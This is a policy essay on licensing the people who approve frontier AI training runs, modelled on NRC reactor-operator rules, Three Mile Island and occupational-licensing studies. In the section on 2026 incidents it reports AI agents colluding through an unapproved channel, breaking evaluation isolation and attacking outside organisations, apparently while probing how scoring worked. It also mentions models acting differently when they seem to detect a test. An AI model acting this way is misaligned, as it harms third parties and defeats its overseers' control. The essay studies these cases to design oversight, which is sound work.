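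Licensing could easily create a moral crumple zone at an AI developer. The clearest example is a licensed engineer who submits jobs that other people have designed and approved. She would have no influence over the run, but after an accident her name would be in the log. Even a licensed authoriser could be in the same position if she had to rely on a two-page summary from the team that wanted the run. The risk grows as AI agents do more of the work, because the licence holder may be the only person involved closely enough to be blamed.

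A licence can give its holder real authority. At a reactor, nobody without a licence may take over the controls, whatever their rank, and a licensed senior operator can approve an emergency departure from the terms of the plant's own licence. A plant manager who wanted to override her would have to find another licence holder willing to risk their own licence. If the job scheduler could not start a training run without an authoriser's approval, the authoriser would have similar power over executives. She might well have more power than she did before, when an executive could tell her to start the run.

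I don't expect the title alone to do this, though, so a regulator could check whether the authority is real. The authoriser needs direct access to the evaluation results and logs, and enough time to read them. If a proper review of a material change takes two hours, she can do four in an eight-hour shift. A developer that sends her fifteen is asking her to sign off on changes she hasn't properly reviewed. The regulator could also look at how often authorisers refuse or send back a plan. An inspector who finds 200 approvals and no refusals should read some of the plans to see whether they were all good enough to approve.

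### A licence that depends on the employer

An authoriser with real authority over her employer would still depend on the employer for her licence, as reactor operators do. Under section 55.31, an operator cannot sit the examination unless the company requests it. At renewal, the company vouches for her training and health, and the NRC may accept the company's statement that she has worked safely.

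Because section 55.55 ties the licence to the job, the company can take away an operator's licence without accusing her of anything, and the NRC has no decision to make. Licences lost this way don't appear in the enforcement figures, so although there were no revocations in 2024, some operators who misbehaved may still have lost their licences, as may some who did nothing wrong.

The arrangement makes sense for a licence that covers only one plant, but it weakens an operator's position when she wants to refuse an instruction. The NRC might take away her licence if she complies, and her employer might end it if she refuses. Unlike someone under a five-year ban, she can qualify again at another plant, but she would need a company willing to sponsor her.

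An operator has some bargaining power because a plant must have a minimum number of licensed people on each shift, and replacing one takes a long time. An AI developer with four or five authorisers might be just as reluctant to lose one in the middle of a run. This protection disappears if the developer sponsors many more authorisers than it needs, because it could then send a doubtful plan to whoever was most likely to approve it. If each of five authorisers independently has an 80% chance of refusing a bad plan, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A developer that can ask each in turn would therefore get its approval about two times in three.

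The remedy is to record refusals. An authoriser who refused a run would enter her reasons in the scheduler, and anyone else who wanted to approve the same plan would have to read them and answer them in writing. The regulator would receive a copy. Executives could still get a second opinion, though not secretly, and sometimes they should, because the first authoriser may be wrong.

### Protection against retaliation

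Section 50.7 of the NRC's rules forbids plants and their contractors from dismissing or otherwise punishing employees for certain protected acts. An employee may report a suspected violation to the NRC or her employer, testify in a proceeding, or refuse to do something unlawful if she has told the employer why it is unlawful. An employee who believes her employer has retaliated against her can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The department can order the company to reinstate her and pay her lost wages. The NRC can fine the company or act against its licence, but it cannot reinstate her.

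The written rules themselves leave gaps in this protection. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC may decide not to penalise a company that discovers and corrects the retaliation itself, or that settles with the employee early. It is normally less lenient if the employee went directly to the NRC, or if the retaliation came from someone above a first-line supervisor. In 2024 the NRC took no escalated action over retaliation. There may have been very little of it, but retaliation is also hard to prove, because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

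For an authoriser, the main weakness of section 50.7 is that it protects a refusal to act only if the act would be unlawful. Suppose a model passes every required test, but the logs show it behaving oddly when it seems to have recognised that it is being tested. The authoriser refuses to approve further training. No rule forbids the run, so she has not refused to do anything unlawful. She could argue that she was reporting a safety concern, but she would have to win that argument after losing her job. A law on launch licences should protect any refusal made in good faith, even if the run would have been legal.

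It should also change what happens to the licence. If an authoriser left within, say, a year of refusing a run, her licence could become dormant instead of expiring, and a new employer could reactivate it after training her on its own systems. The old employer would have to explain her departure to the regulator. An employer could still refuse her a promotion or give her dull work, and no rule will prevent all of that. These changes would also protect some people who refuse runs for bad reasons, so the developer must remain free to dismiss an authoriser for incompetence if it can show evidence.

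### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 are useful for checking these ideas because in both, AI models attacked real organisations during tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried it out.

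In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of agents that were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

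Anthropic disclosed its own case on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

Neither company appears to have named anyone who approved these evaluations. There may have been no single approver, since a testing team often has standing permission to run its own tests. The draft definition of a launch licence wouldn't have required one, because it covers only training runs above a computing threshold and the first use of a model outside the team that trained and tested it. This is a serious gap, because a test of hacking ability deliberately encourages a model to do something dangerous. The definition should also require an authoriser's approval before a developer tests a covered model's ability to attack computer systems, however little computing the test uses.

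Suppose the definition had included this. An authoriser at OpenAI would have known that the test involved hacking and that its safety depended on keeping the agents isolated, even though she could hardly have predicted that hundreds of them would cooperate in an attack on another company. She could have asked who had tried to break the isolation, and when. The question would have been even more useful in Anthropic's case, because a second person can check a configuration before the test starts. A check might still have missed the error if the settings looked right on paper, so the authoriser would have needed the results of a live trial.

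A licence would probably have done less to stop the attacks once they began. The attack on Hugging Face lasted up to three days, and OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until a week after it ended. Someone on duty with the authority to halt the evaluation could not have used that authority without an alert. The authoriser could have refused to start the evaluation until the monitoring worked, but the developer would have had to build it.

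A developer could introduce all these checks without a licensing system. Licensing would give someone a personal reason to insist on them and legal protection for doing so. That might matter a good deal when a team is rushing to finish an evaluation before a release. It is hard to say more without knowing what the people involved were told and whether any of them objected.

It is easier to say whom a regulator should have punished. If an engineer had entered a wrong setting and the developer had no independent check, suspending her would clearly have made her a moral crumple zone. Under its policy, the NRC would normally penalise the company instead. The answer would be different if a licensed authoriser had signed a statement that the isolation had passed a live trial, knowing that no trial had taken place.

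## Reactors that no longer need individually licensed operators

The NRC has begun to drop the requirement for individual operator licences at some new reactors. Part 53, a voluntary alternative to its older rules for licensing plants, sorts plants by whether their safety depends on the people who run them. The Commission affirmed the rule on 25 March 2026 and published it on 30 March, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. The rule took effect on 29 April. Congress had given the agency until the end of 2027 to finish it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

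An *operator-dependent* plant, which the rule calls an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", needs people to limit an accident once it has begun. Its operators must hold individual licences under sections 53.760 to 53.795, which eCFR's *§ 53.760 Operator licensing* (2026) reserves for such plants. A *self-reliant* plant limits accidents without human help, and its operators work under a *general licence*, which the regulation grants to everyone who meets stated conditions, with no individual application.

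The NRC decides a plant's class when it approves the plant's operating licence. Existing plants hold licences under the older rules, so their operators remain under Part 55. The new rule is a few months old, so nobody can yet judge from experience how well the general licence works.

### Five criteria for a self-reliant plant

A plant counts as self-reliant only if the NRC finds that it meets all five criteria in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

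1. The plant meets the rule's safety limits, including those on radiation dose after an accident, without relying on human action to mitigate the event.
2. A systematic risk assessment shows that the plant also meets the criteria for every event analysed, again without human action.
3. An analysis of which jobs fall to people and which to equipment shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
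4. The plant relies only on safety features that no credible human error can disable, and that would not credibly need anyone to operate them by hand if equipment failed.
5. The plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, without any important human action.

A *credited human action* is something a person must do for the plant to pass its safety analysis. Suppose the analysis of a broken pipe assumes that an operator opens a valve within half an hour, and the fuel would overheat if she didn't. Her action is credited, so the plant is not self-reliant, even if she would almost certainly open the valve in time.

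The criterion on human error goes further, because an operator can also do harm by acting when she shouldn't. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators then cut back the water they supplied. A plant with similar pumps and controls would fail this criterion no matter how reliably the pumps started. A small reactor that lost enough heat through its walls to protect the fuel, without pumps or valves, would be much more likely to pass.

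It is unclear how far software can satisfy these criteria. One commenter on the draft rule wanted "digital software/controls" added to the ways of protecting a plant against human error. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) refused because it wanted highly robust mechanisms, either inherent in the design or engineered for the purpose. But in reply to another comment, it said companies could meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. So a company can apparently use software, but cannot meet them simply by showing that a program does the work instead of a person.

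On defence in depth, the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which one commenter called excessive. The NRC narrowed the criterion to *important* human actions because it did not want to discourage companies from letting operators add a further layer. The trade association NEI suggested that a plant might pass if nobody had to act for 72 hours, or perhaps seven days. The NRC rejected any fixed period as arbitrary. The plant has to reach a defined, stable end state without credited human action, however long that takes.

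### What the general licence keeps and drops

eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026) issues the licence in one sentence, to any individual whose job may involve manipulating the plant's controls and who observes the section's restrictions. It covers directing other operators too, so there is no separate senior grade. The company may not put someone in such a job until she has passed its programme. The licence covers only the plant or plants where she works, and under eCFR's *§ 53.820 Cessation of individual applicability* (2026) it ends when she leaves the job.

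The employer runs the training, examinations and requalification, but the NRC must approve the programmes before the employer uses them. eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026) requires each operator to practise on the plant's controls or a suitable simulator, and to pass an examination on a representative sample of what the job requires. The employer must let an NRC representative attend. An operator who fails requalification must stop licensed work until she retrains and passes a retake.

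| | Individual licence under Part 53 | General licence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining it | Application to the NRC | Appointment to the job after passing the company's programme |
| Initial examination | NRC approves each one in advance | NRC approves the programme but not each examination |
| Requalification examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval in the approved programme |
| Staying in practice | Simulator time does not count | Simulator time can count |
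| Medical standard | Yes | None in Part 53 |
| Expiry | Six years, then renewal | None while the holder keeps the job |
| Notice to the NRC | When an operator leaves or no longer needs the licence | A list of names once a year |

The rules on personal conduct hardly change. The Part 55 bans on alcohol, illegal drugs and working while impaired carry over, as does the duty to report a felony conviction within 30 days. One commenter wanted operators to report arrests within one or two weeks, but the NRC kept the requirement to report convictions because people are presumed innocent until a court finds otherwise.

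The NRC can still suspend an individual operator, on much the same grounds as under Part 55, including hazardous conduct. The draft left some doubt about whether a suspension would apply to one person or to everyone at the plant, so the NRC reworded it.

The NRC estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using general licences. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had complained before the final rule that it could see little reduction in paperwork. The final rule did not entirely satisfy the industry, and in slides about it NEI (2026) still saw no appreciable reduction in the training records that companies must keep.

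### The NRC's reasons and the objections

The NRC received 915 comments on Part 53 in 152 submissions, and some of the sharpest disagreement was over whether operators still mattered. Hybrid Power Technologies, which filed dozens of submissions, thought the draft was fixated on operators and ignored how automated future plants would be. The NRC replied that a plant needs individually licensed operators if its safety relies on them, however automated it is, and that even a plant with very little automation might not need them.

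New York State made the opposite complaint in its submission, asking that the new operators hold much the same licence as other operators, with similar medical examinations. The NRC answered that the new operators would have no role in fulfilling safety functions and so would need less oversight. That is reasonable if the safety analysis is right. If the analysis has missed something, operators whom the NRC has checked less thoroughly may have to deal with an accident that nobody expected them to face. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators had good reason to trust a shutdown system that could briefly raise the reactor's power.

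The final rule includes some protection against a faulty analysis. Licensed operators at both classes of plant must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. The draft required this only at self-reliant plants, and a commenter pointed out the gap. After changing the plant, the company must also make sure the design still meets the five criteria.

A licence may seem unnecessary for operators at a self-reliant plant if they hardly affect safety. One commenter proposed treating them like the plant's other trained staff, and Hybrid Power Technologies wanted the NRC to accept companies' own certificates. The NRC said the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ruled this out because it requires uniform conditions for licensing operators. The general licence is therefore partly a way to satisfy the Act with as little procedure as possible. No such law covers people who launch training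 runs, so a general licence for them would need a practical justification.

The NRC also declined to require one person on each shift to be in charge of the whole plant, which it thought too restrictive for such varied designs. That makes sense if no human decision is critical. In a training run, authority can easily be spread across a committee until no one person holds it, so naming a person in charge is among the more useful requirements a licence could include.

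### Microreactors and other pending rules

A further proposal would take the same approach to very small reactors. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, published on 1 May 2026, would create a new Part 57 for reactors of a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. These reactors might serve remote towns or military bases. Companies could design them for remote or autonomous operation, according to *Proposed Part 57*, a summary on the NRC's website. Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57* reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

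The safety of that arrangement depends on what happens when several reactors need attention at once. Suppose one operator looks after 20 reactors and each needs half an hour of her time a week. She can manage those ten hours of work if the calls are spread out. But if a storm shuts down all 20 reactors together, the last will wait nine and a half hours for her. A regulator could accept this only if every reactor would remain safe in the meantime.

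Part 57 would keep individual licences for some reactors. In a correction of 15 May, the NRC listed one group of sections on general licences and another on individual licences for "operator-dependent facilities", including medical requirements. Part 57 would also let some companies write their own drug, alcohol and fatigue programmes. The notice gives two conditions for this, that the reactor needs no operator action to stay within its safety criterion, or that no credible operator or maintenance error could breach that criterion. Because the notice joins them with "or", meeting either would apparently be enough, whereas Part 53 requires a self-reliant plant to meet both. This may only be loose drafting, but a reactor that needs no operator action can still be vulnerable to operator or maintenance errors.

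The proposal would treat work at a remote control station the same as work on site for companies that stay within the NRC's fatigue rules. An AI developer whose engineers supervise runs from home would need the same provision. According to the notice, behavioural observation may work less well in small teams, because members of a close group may hesitate to speak out about unsafe practices. Frontier training teams could easily have this problem.

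Part 57 does not yet appear to be final. Comments closed on 15 June, and a presidential order requires the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled in May from the agency's schedule, lists publication for 1 December. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC called its rule on demonstration reactors its first major change under the order, so Part 57 was evidently still pending when the agency finalised that rule.

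Neither Part 57 nor the NRC's large licensing package of July would amend Part 55. The Part 57 notice lists 22 parts of the regulations, but not Part 55, and the July package covers Parts 2, 50 to 54, 71 and 100, according to Power Magazine. The revision of Part 55 is in a separate rulemaking on licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight, which the NRC appears to have proposed in September. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance timeline gave 10 July for the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule, so the final rule may be late too. For now, operators at existing plants still need the same individual licences.

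### A training run against the five criteria

An AI regulator could borrow Part 53's principle for deciding who needs an individual licence. People need one where safety depends on what they do, or where their mistakes could defeat the safety features, regardless of how difficult or expensive the machine is.

Suppose the 100-day run from the earlier example ends with a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes code and the cluster executes it. A regulator would worry that the code might reach an outside machine, that somebody might steal a checkpoint, or that the model might acquire a dangerous ability.

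A reactor's safety analysis calculates a radiation dose that the NRC can compare with a legal limit, but training runs have no agreed unit of harm. A developer could set a narrower limit, such as no unauthorised connections to machines outside the cluster, and make the run pause automatically if the limit is breached. For dangerous abilities, the nearest equivalent would be to halt training automatically when the model reaches a certain test score. That limit would be much less reliable than one on radiation dose, because specialists disagree about what such scores mean.

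The risk assessment would be harder still. If a developer claimed that its isolation would fail in fewer than one run in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence from experience alone, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. It might start only a few covered runs a year. Reactor designers also lack that much experience of accidents, but they can calculate much of the risk from physics and from the failure rates of individual parts. A developer has failure rates for its chips and cables, but none for the ways a new model's code might get round a restriction.

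The analysis of functions gives a clearer result, because a training run fails that criterion by design. Under the draft definition of a launch licence, a person decides whether test results support a run and whether a change to the data is material, so the developer has assigned safety functions to people. A developer could use software to block any run with incomplete paperwork, but somebody would still have to judge the evidence in it.

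Current practice looks weakest on the human-error criterion. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations that people had misconfigured. Those were tests, not training runs, but a training run in which the model uses tools depends on similar settings for its isolation, and one wrong setting may be enough to remove it. The closest equivalent to a reactor that cools through its walls would be a cluster with no physical connection to the outside. That would be a real improvement, though staff would still have to load data onto the cluster, and somebody could still plug in a cable.

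The NRC's wording in Part 53 covers human errors and equipment failures, but in a training run the model itself could also defeat a safeguard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were supposed to be isolated but had found a way to communicate. An AI version of the criterion would have to exclude safety features that the model's own code could disable, as well as those that an engineer could disable by mistake.

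Defence in depth also currently needs people, because pausing a training run does not stop a program that has already copied itself elsewhere. By the NRC's reasoning about time limits, people would still be needed even if tracing the copy could wait three days, because the event could not reach a safe end state without human action.

So a long reinforcement-learning run with tools would be operator-dependent. Initial training comes closer to self-reliance. If nothing executes the model's output and the cluster has no outside connection, the model's code can't escape, and an automatic pause leaves the run in a stable state. An administrator could still steal a checkpoint, and the finished model may be dangerous once people use it. Even so, a developer might be able to show that nobody has to watch the run at night.

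### Whether the reactor model fits an authoriser

One could conclude from Part 53 that the reactor licence is the wrong model for an authoriser. She reads and approves a plan, but she need not be present during the run and does not control an accident minute by minute. If the NRC is prepared to give up individual licences for people who sit at a reactor's controls, it seems strange to introduce them for authorisers, who never use any controls.

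The part of this argument about speed is weak. The five criteria contain no time limit, and the NRC refused to add one, so an action someone must take within a week counts as much as one they must take within a minute.

The argument is stronger on timing. The actions that the NRC credits to operators mostly come after something has gone wrong, while an authoriser's approval comes before. Part 55 does not require licences for people at nuclear plants who make important decisions in advance, such as managers and the engineers who plan each fuel load. Strictly applied, then, the principle would give an individual licence to the person on duty during a tool-using run, who can suspend jobs when an alert arrives, but not obviously to the authoriser.

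However, a plant manager decides to start a reactor only after the NRC has reviewed the design, set operating limits and licensed the plant. An AI authoriser may be approving a run that nobody outside the company has reviewed. Her judgement must partly substitute for the design approval a reactor gets, and if she is wrong, the run could lack a safeguard that everyone believes is there. The criterion on functions required for safety is broad enough to cover this reliance on her judgement. The case for licensing the authoriser would be weaker if a regulator reviewed each run in advance.

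The opposite conclusion is that AI developers have not earned an exemption from individual licensing. Under Part 53, a plant's operators need individual licences until the company demonstrates that the plant is safe without human action. No developer has demonstrated anything similar for a frontier training run, and the incidents of 2026 make it harder to believe that one soon will.

The safety of a training run does depend on people's judgement, but that doesn't establish that launch staff should be licensed. Congress required reactor operators to have licences long before Part 53 let some reactors run without individually licensed operators. AI authorisers have no existing requirement to be exempt from. Their role in safety is a reason to care who they are, but Part 53 offers no evidence that an examination would select better people.

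A reactor's designers can rely on an operator to open a valve only if her instruments will show that it needs opening and she has time to reach it. A developer can reasonably rely on an authoriser to refuse a run that has had no live test of its isolation, and on the person on duty to halt a run after an alert. But if nobody can tell from the test results whether a model is safe to train further, the authoriser's signature on that point adds nothing to the safety case, even if she is licensed.

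The argument from unproven safety therefore holds for the person supervising a run with tools, and for the parts of the authoriser's job that she can do reliably. The reactor model fits poorly for her hardest task, which is judging what the AI model will become.

### A general licence for launch staff

A regulator unsure about individual licences could start with a general licence, set out in a rule. It would cover anyone a developer employs to approve covered runs, once they passed the developer's training and examination. They would not have to apply to the regulator, but the regulator would approve each developer's programme in advance, keep a list of authorisers, and be able to bar any of them.

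Such a system would be quick to set up. With six developers and eight authorisers at each, the regulator would have to approve six programmes instead of examining 48 people. A new authoriser could begin work on the day she passed her developer's examination. The regulator would not have to write an examination in a subject that changes every few months, but it would still have to be able to recognise a bad one.

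The regulator's shortage of expert staff is a much better reason for choosing this approach than the money saved, which would be small. The NRC's estimated saving of $2 million for a plant would pay for ten hours on the 100,000-chip cluster, at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

A general licence would also do more than a ban on deliberate misconduct like the one in section 50.5. The regulator would know who the authorisers were before anything went wrong, and each would have passed a programme it had approved. It could also suspend someone for hazardous conduct without having to prove that she meant to break a rule.

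Part 53's annual list of names would not work for AI. It may be enough at a reactor where staff change slowly and have little effect on safety. But someone who started the job at an AI developer the day after the list was submitted could approve a 100-day run that finished more than eight months before the regulator received her name. Developers should have to register each authoriser before her first approval, and the scheduler should reject approvals from anyone not on the register.

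An AI rule should also state that a suspended authoriser cannot gain a new general licence by changing jobs. Section 53.810 lets the NRC suspend an individual, but it ties the licence to her current employer's plants and does not specify what happens if she changes employer. Section 53.815 requires companies to keep an operator's examination answers only while she works there. An investigation of a training run might begin after the authoriser has left, so AI developers should keep such records for several years.

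The biggest weakness is that the developer would mark its own staff's examinations. Some of the cheating at Three Mile Island took place on tests the company ran. A regulator could attend some examinations without warning and re-mark a sample of the answers. It would still have less control than if it examined people itself, and it would usually learn that an authoriser was incompetent only after she had approved something.

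The NRC grants general licences at plants where it has found that operators' mistakes can do little harm. Under this design, an AI regulator would instead grant them because it did not yet know how to examine the people whose mistakes mattered. That is defensible as a temporary measure, but the regulator should not treat the general licence as evidence that the work is low-risk.

It could then move towards individual licences where exams are most feasible, starting with people who supervise tool-using runs and tests of hacking ability. Examiners can already assess whether someone halts a job in time. If a developer later showed that a class of run met all five criteria, including protection against the model's own code, the developer's staff could return to the general licence for those runs. The developer would have to show this again after any material change to the model, the tools or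 the cluster.

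## Whether licensing operators made reactors safer, and what it costs

Moving from a general licence to individual ones makes sense only if examining each person improves the work. The most serious accident at an American power reactor casts some doubt on whether it does, because the four men running Three Mile Island's second reactor in the early hours of 28 March 1979 all held NRC licences.

### Licensed operators at Three Mile Island

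President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead a commission investigating the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It traced those mistakes to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to pass on earlier warnings.

The operators' worst mistake was cutting back the emergency water. They judged how much water the reactor held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. They had learnt never to let this tank fill, because the pressure would then be hard to control. But the stuck valve was at the top of the tank. As water escaped and the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere and pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was losing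 water. The operators concluded they had too much water and throttled the pumps, and about half the core eventually melted.

The operators had practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. It did not match their control room, and it could not show the water level rising while the pressure fell.

The commission called the operators' training greatly deficient, yet it met the NRC's standards, and candidates from Three Mile Island had scored above the national average on the licensing examination. The NRC then judged candidates by their average mark, so someone could fail the sections on emergency procedures and equipment and still get a licence. The NRC also set no minimum level of education.

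More than 100 alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had already made almost the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open there, and they cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so no damage followed. In February 1978 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memorandum warning that the same error could be disastrous under other conditions and urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The operators at Three Mile Island had still received none when the accident there began thirteen months later.

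A harder examination would have dealt with only part of this. In 1978 the accepted teaching was that operators must never let the pressuriser fill, and an examiner would probably have given full marks to a candidate who said so. An examination can bring people up to their field's level of knowledge, but it will also pass on the field's mistakes. This would be a bigger problem for AI, where much less is settled.

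### What changed after 1979

In 1980 the NRC raised the pass mark on the operator licensing exam from 70% to 80% and required at least 70% in each section, so that candidates could no longer offset a low mark on emergencies with high marks in reactor theory. In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC, in section 306 of the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, to set simulator training requirements for operators. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) still cites that section as the legal basis for its simulator rules.

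The NRC rewrote Part 55 in 1987. The new rule made simulators a normal part of the operating test, set out the content of both parts of the examination, and strengthened requalification testing. It also introduced the systems approach, the current method of basing training on an analysis of operators' tasks. Most of the present licensing requirements therefore date from after the accident, although Congress had required licences since 1954.

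The power companies had reason to make changes of their own. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, points out in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, and that the whole industry suffered for failures at one plant. In December 1979 the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff borrowed from other power companies visits each plant to watch people work. INPO then rates the plant. The rating is confidential, but the other companies' chief executives learn it, and a poor one can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

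INPO also runs the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which includes the National Nuclear Accrediting Board. According to an NRC plan for reviewing its examination standard, accredited programmes usually use the academy's guidelines on education and experience as their entry requirements. So the industry's own body largely decides who may train for a licence that the NRC then grants or refuses.

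INPO collects incident reports and sends the lessons to every plant, which addressed the failure that had let the 1978 warning get lost. Licensing individual operators could not have done this. Similarly, an authoriser at one AI developer can ask about a misconfigured test at another only if she has heard of it.

### The safety record

By most measures American reactors then became much safer. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that significant events, as the NRC defines them, fell from 2.38 per reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The plants also became more reliable. The median plant could deliver 62.7% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of the 95 reactors under NRC oversight were in the top performance category for 2025.

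Operators had licences before the accident as well as after it, so the licence requirement cannot explain this improvement. Stricter examinations might explain some of it, but the NRC and the companies introduced them alongside redesigned control rooms, better equipment, more inspectors on site and an extra engineer on every shift. The companies also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to instrument readings without first working out which accident they were facing. At Three Mile Island this could have mattered more than any examination, because the operators had the wrong diagnosis for over two hours.

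To separate the effects, researchers would need similar plants without licensed operators, and the United States has none. Economists can study other changes because only some plants went through them. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared plants sold to independent power companies with plants that stayed under regulated ownership. She found that safety did not get worse after a sale and may have improved on some measures.

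Comparing countries gives rough evidence of whether licensing operators makes reactors safer. In Britain and France, the state doesn't license control room staff individually. The company that runs the plant authorises them, under the regulator's supervision. Neither country has had an accident at a power reactor as serious as Three Mile Island. Serious accidents are so rare that this proves little, but it suggests that a country can run reactors safely without a state examination for each operator.

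### What the pass rates show

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 - 2022* reports 6,769 passes and 449 failures on the operator licensing examination since 2007, a pass rate of about 94%. Of the failures, 345 were on the written examination and 104 on the operating test. At least 70% of written examinations each year had no failures. The pass rate for senior operators rose steadily over the decade, mainly because candidates did better on the operating test.

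The plants wrote about 92% of the exams in those ten years. The NRC publishes separate pass rates for the exams it writes, but it wrote only two to five a year, so any difference in pass rates between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

A useful examination and a useless one can both have a high pass rate. Suppose that one candidate in ten is unfit to run a reactor. An examination that failed half of the unfit candidates and about one in 75 of the others would pass about 94% of candidates and cut the share of unfit people among new operators from 10% to about 5%. Failing 6% of candidates at random would give the same pass rate but leave the share at 10%. The pass rate also excludes the weak trainees whom companies drop before the examination, and the prospect of an outside test may make companies stricter about dropping them.

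To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to compare candidates' marks with their later work in the control room. The NRC's published results cover only the examination. The comparison would be difficult even with data on later work, because people who fail do not go on shift and those who pass have similar marks. Average written marks for operators ranged only from about 84% to 92% over the decade.

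When the NRC asked for comments on the paperwork for Part 55, Duke Energy replied that the information in licence renewals was unnecessary because inspectors already review operators' test performance and licence conditions every two years. The NRC agreed that the inspections cover this but said it could not drop the renewal form without changing the rule.

### Midwives, dentists and other occupations

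Better evidence comes from occupations that some states licensed and others did not. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when 22 states began licensing them. Early in that period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife in charge, so a change in the quality of midwives could show up directly in maternal deaths.

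The researchers compared the change in maternal deaths in each state after its law took effect with the change over the same years in states whose requirements had stayed the same. They controlled for differences in population, other health laws, and the quality of water and milk. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12% under the fullest set of controls. These states averaged 648 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, so the reduction was about 50 per 100,000.

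Several checks support the result. Deaths were not already falling in the year before a law took effect. A general improvement in hygiene should also have reduced deaths from blood poisoning and tetanus outside childbirth, but those deaths did not fall with the midwifery laws. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if licensing affected only those births, it cut deaths among them by about 18%. This estimate assumes that the laws did not lead mothers to switch from midwives to doctors, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

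The benefits may also have lasted. *Long-Term Health Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2023) used American death records from 1979 to 2020 and found that people born under a midwifery law had 2.5% lower cumulative death rates.

This is good evidence that licensing can save lives, but much weaker evidence that examinations do. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence without a test, while California, Washington and Wisconsin required a diploma and an examination. Several states also forbade midwives to use forceps or drugs, or made them call a doctor if labour went wrong. The 7% to 8% is an average over all these laws, and some of it may have come from simple rules about what to avoid and when to get help. An AI regulator could impose rules like these without examining anybody.

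Most states licensed doctors by 1900, but studies from the period found that mothers died more often under a doctor's care than under a trained midwife's. Doctors used forceps too readily and carried infections from other patients. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they were licensed to follow their profession's standard practice, parts of which were dangerous.

Studies of other occupations have found smaller benefits or none. Anderson and colleagues describe research finding that Air Force recruits who grew up in states with strict licensing of dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work cost more in those states. Barring nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled medicines did not affect infant deaths but raised the price of check-ups for healthy children. State rules on child care improved its quality but reduced the number of centres.

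Licensing can also widen access if it makes a practice legal. Kiser (2024) found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives without nursing degrees, with little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies.

In *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), the Obama administration reviewed research on many occupations and reported that only two of twelve studies linked stricter licensing to better quality. It estimated that licensing raises prices by 3% to 16%. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment in the occupation by about 29%. They found that, on balance, it leaves both workers and customers worse off.

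The effects on wages and prices hardly matter for frontier AI, since developers would scarcely notice a 15% pay rise for a few dozen engineers. A smaller supply of authorisers could matter more, because a developer short of them would have to delay training runs or overwork the authorisers it had.

These studies also mostly concern customers who cannot judge a service before they buy it, whereas an AI developer can judge its own engineers quite well. But the developer may choose someone who is compliant as well as competent, since other people will bear most of the harm if a run goes wrong. An examination does not prevent that. Protection for people who refuse, and the threat of losing the licence, might help, but few of the occupations studied involve having to refuse an employer.

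### Testing the licence before relying on it

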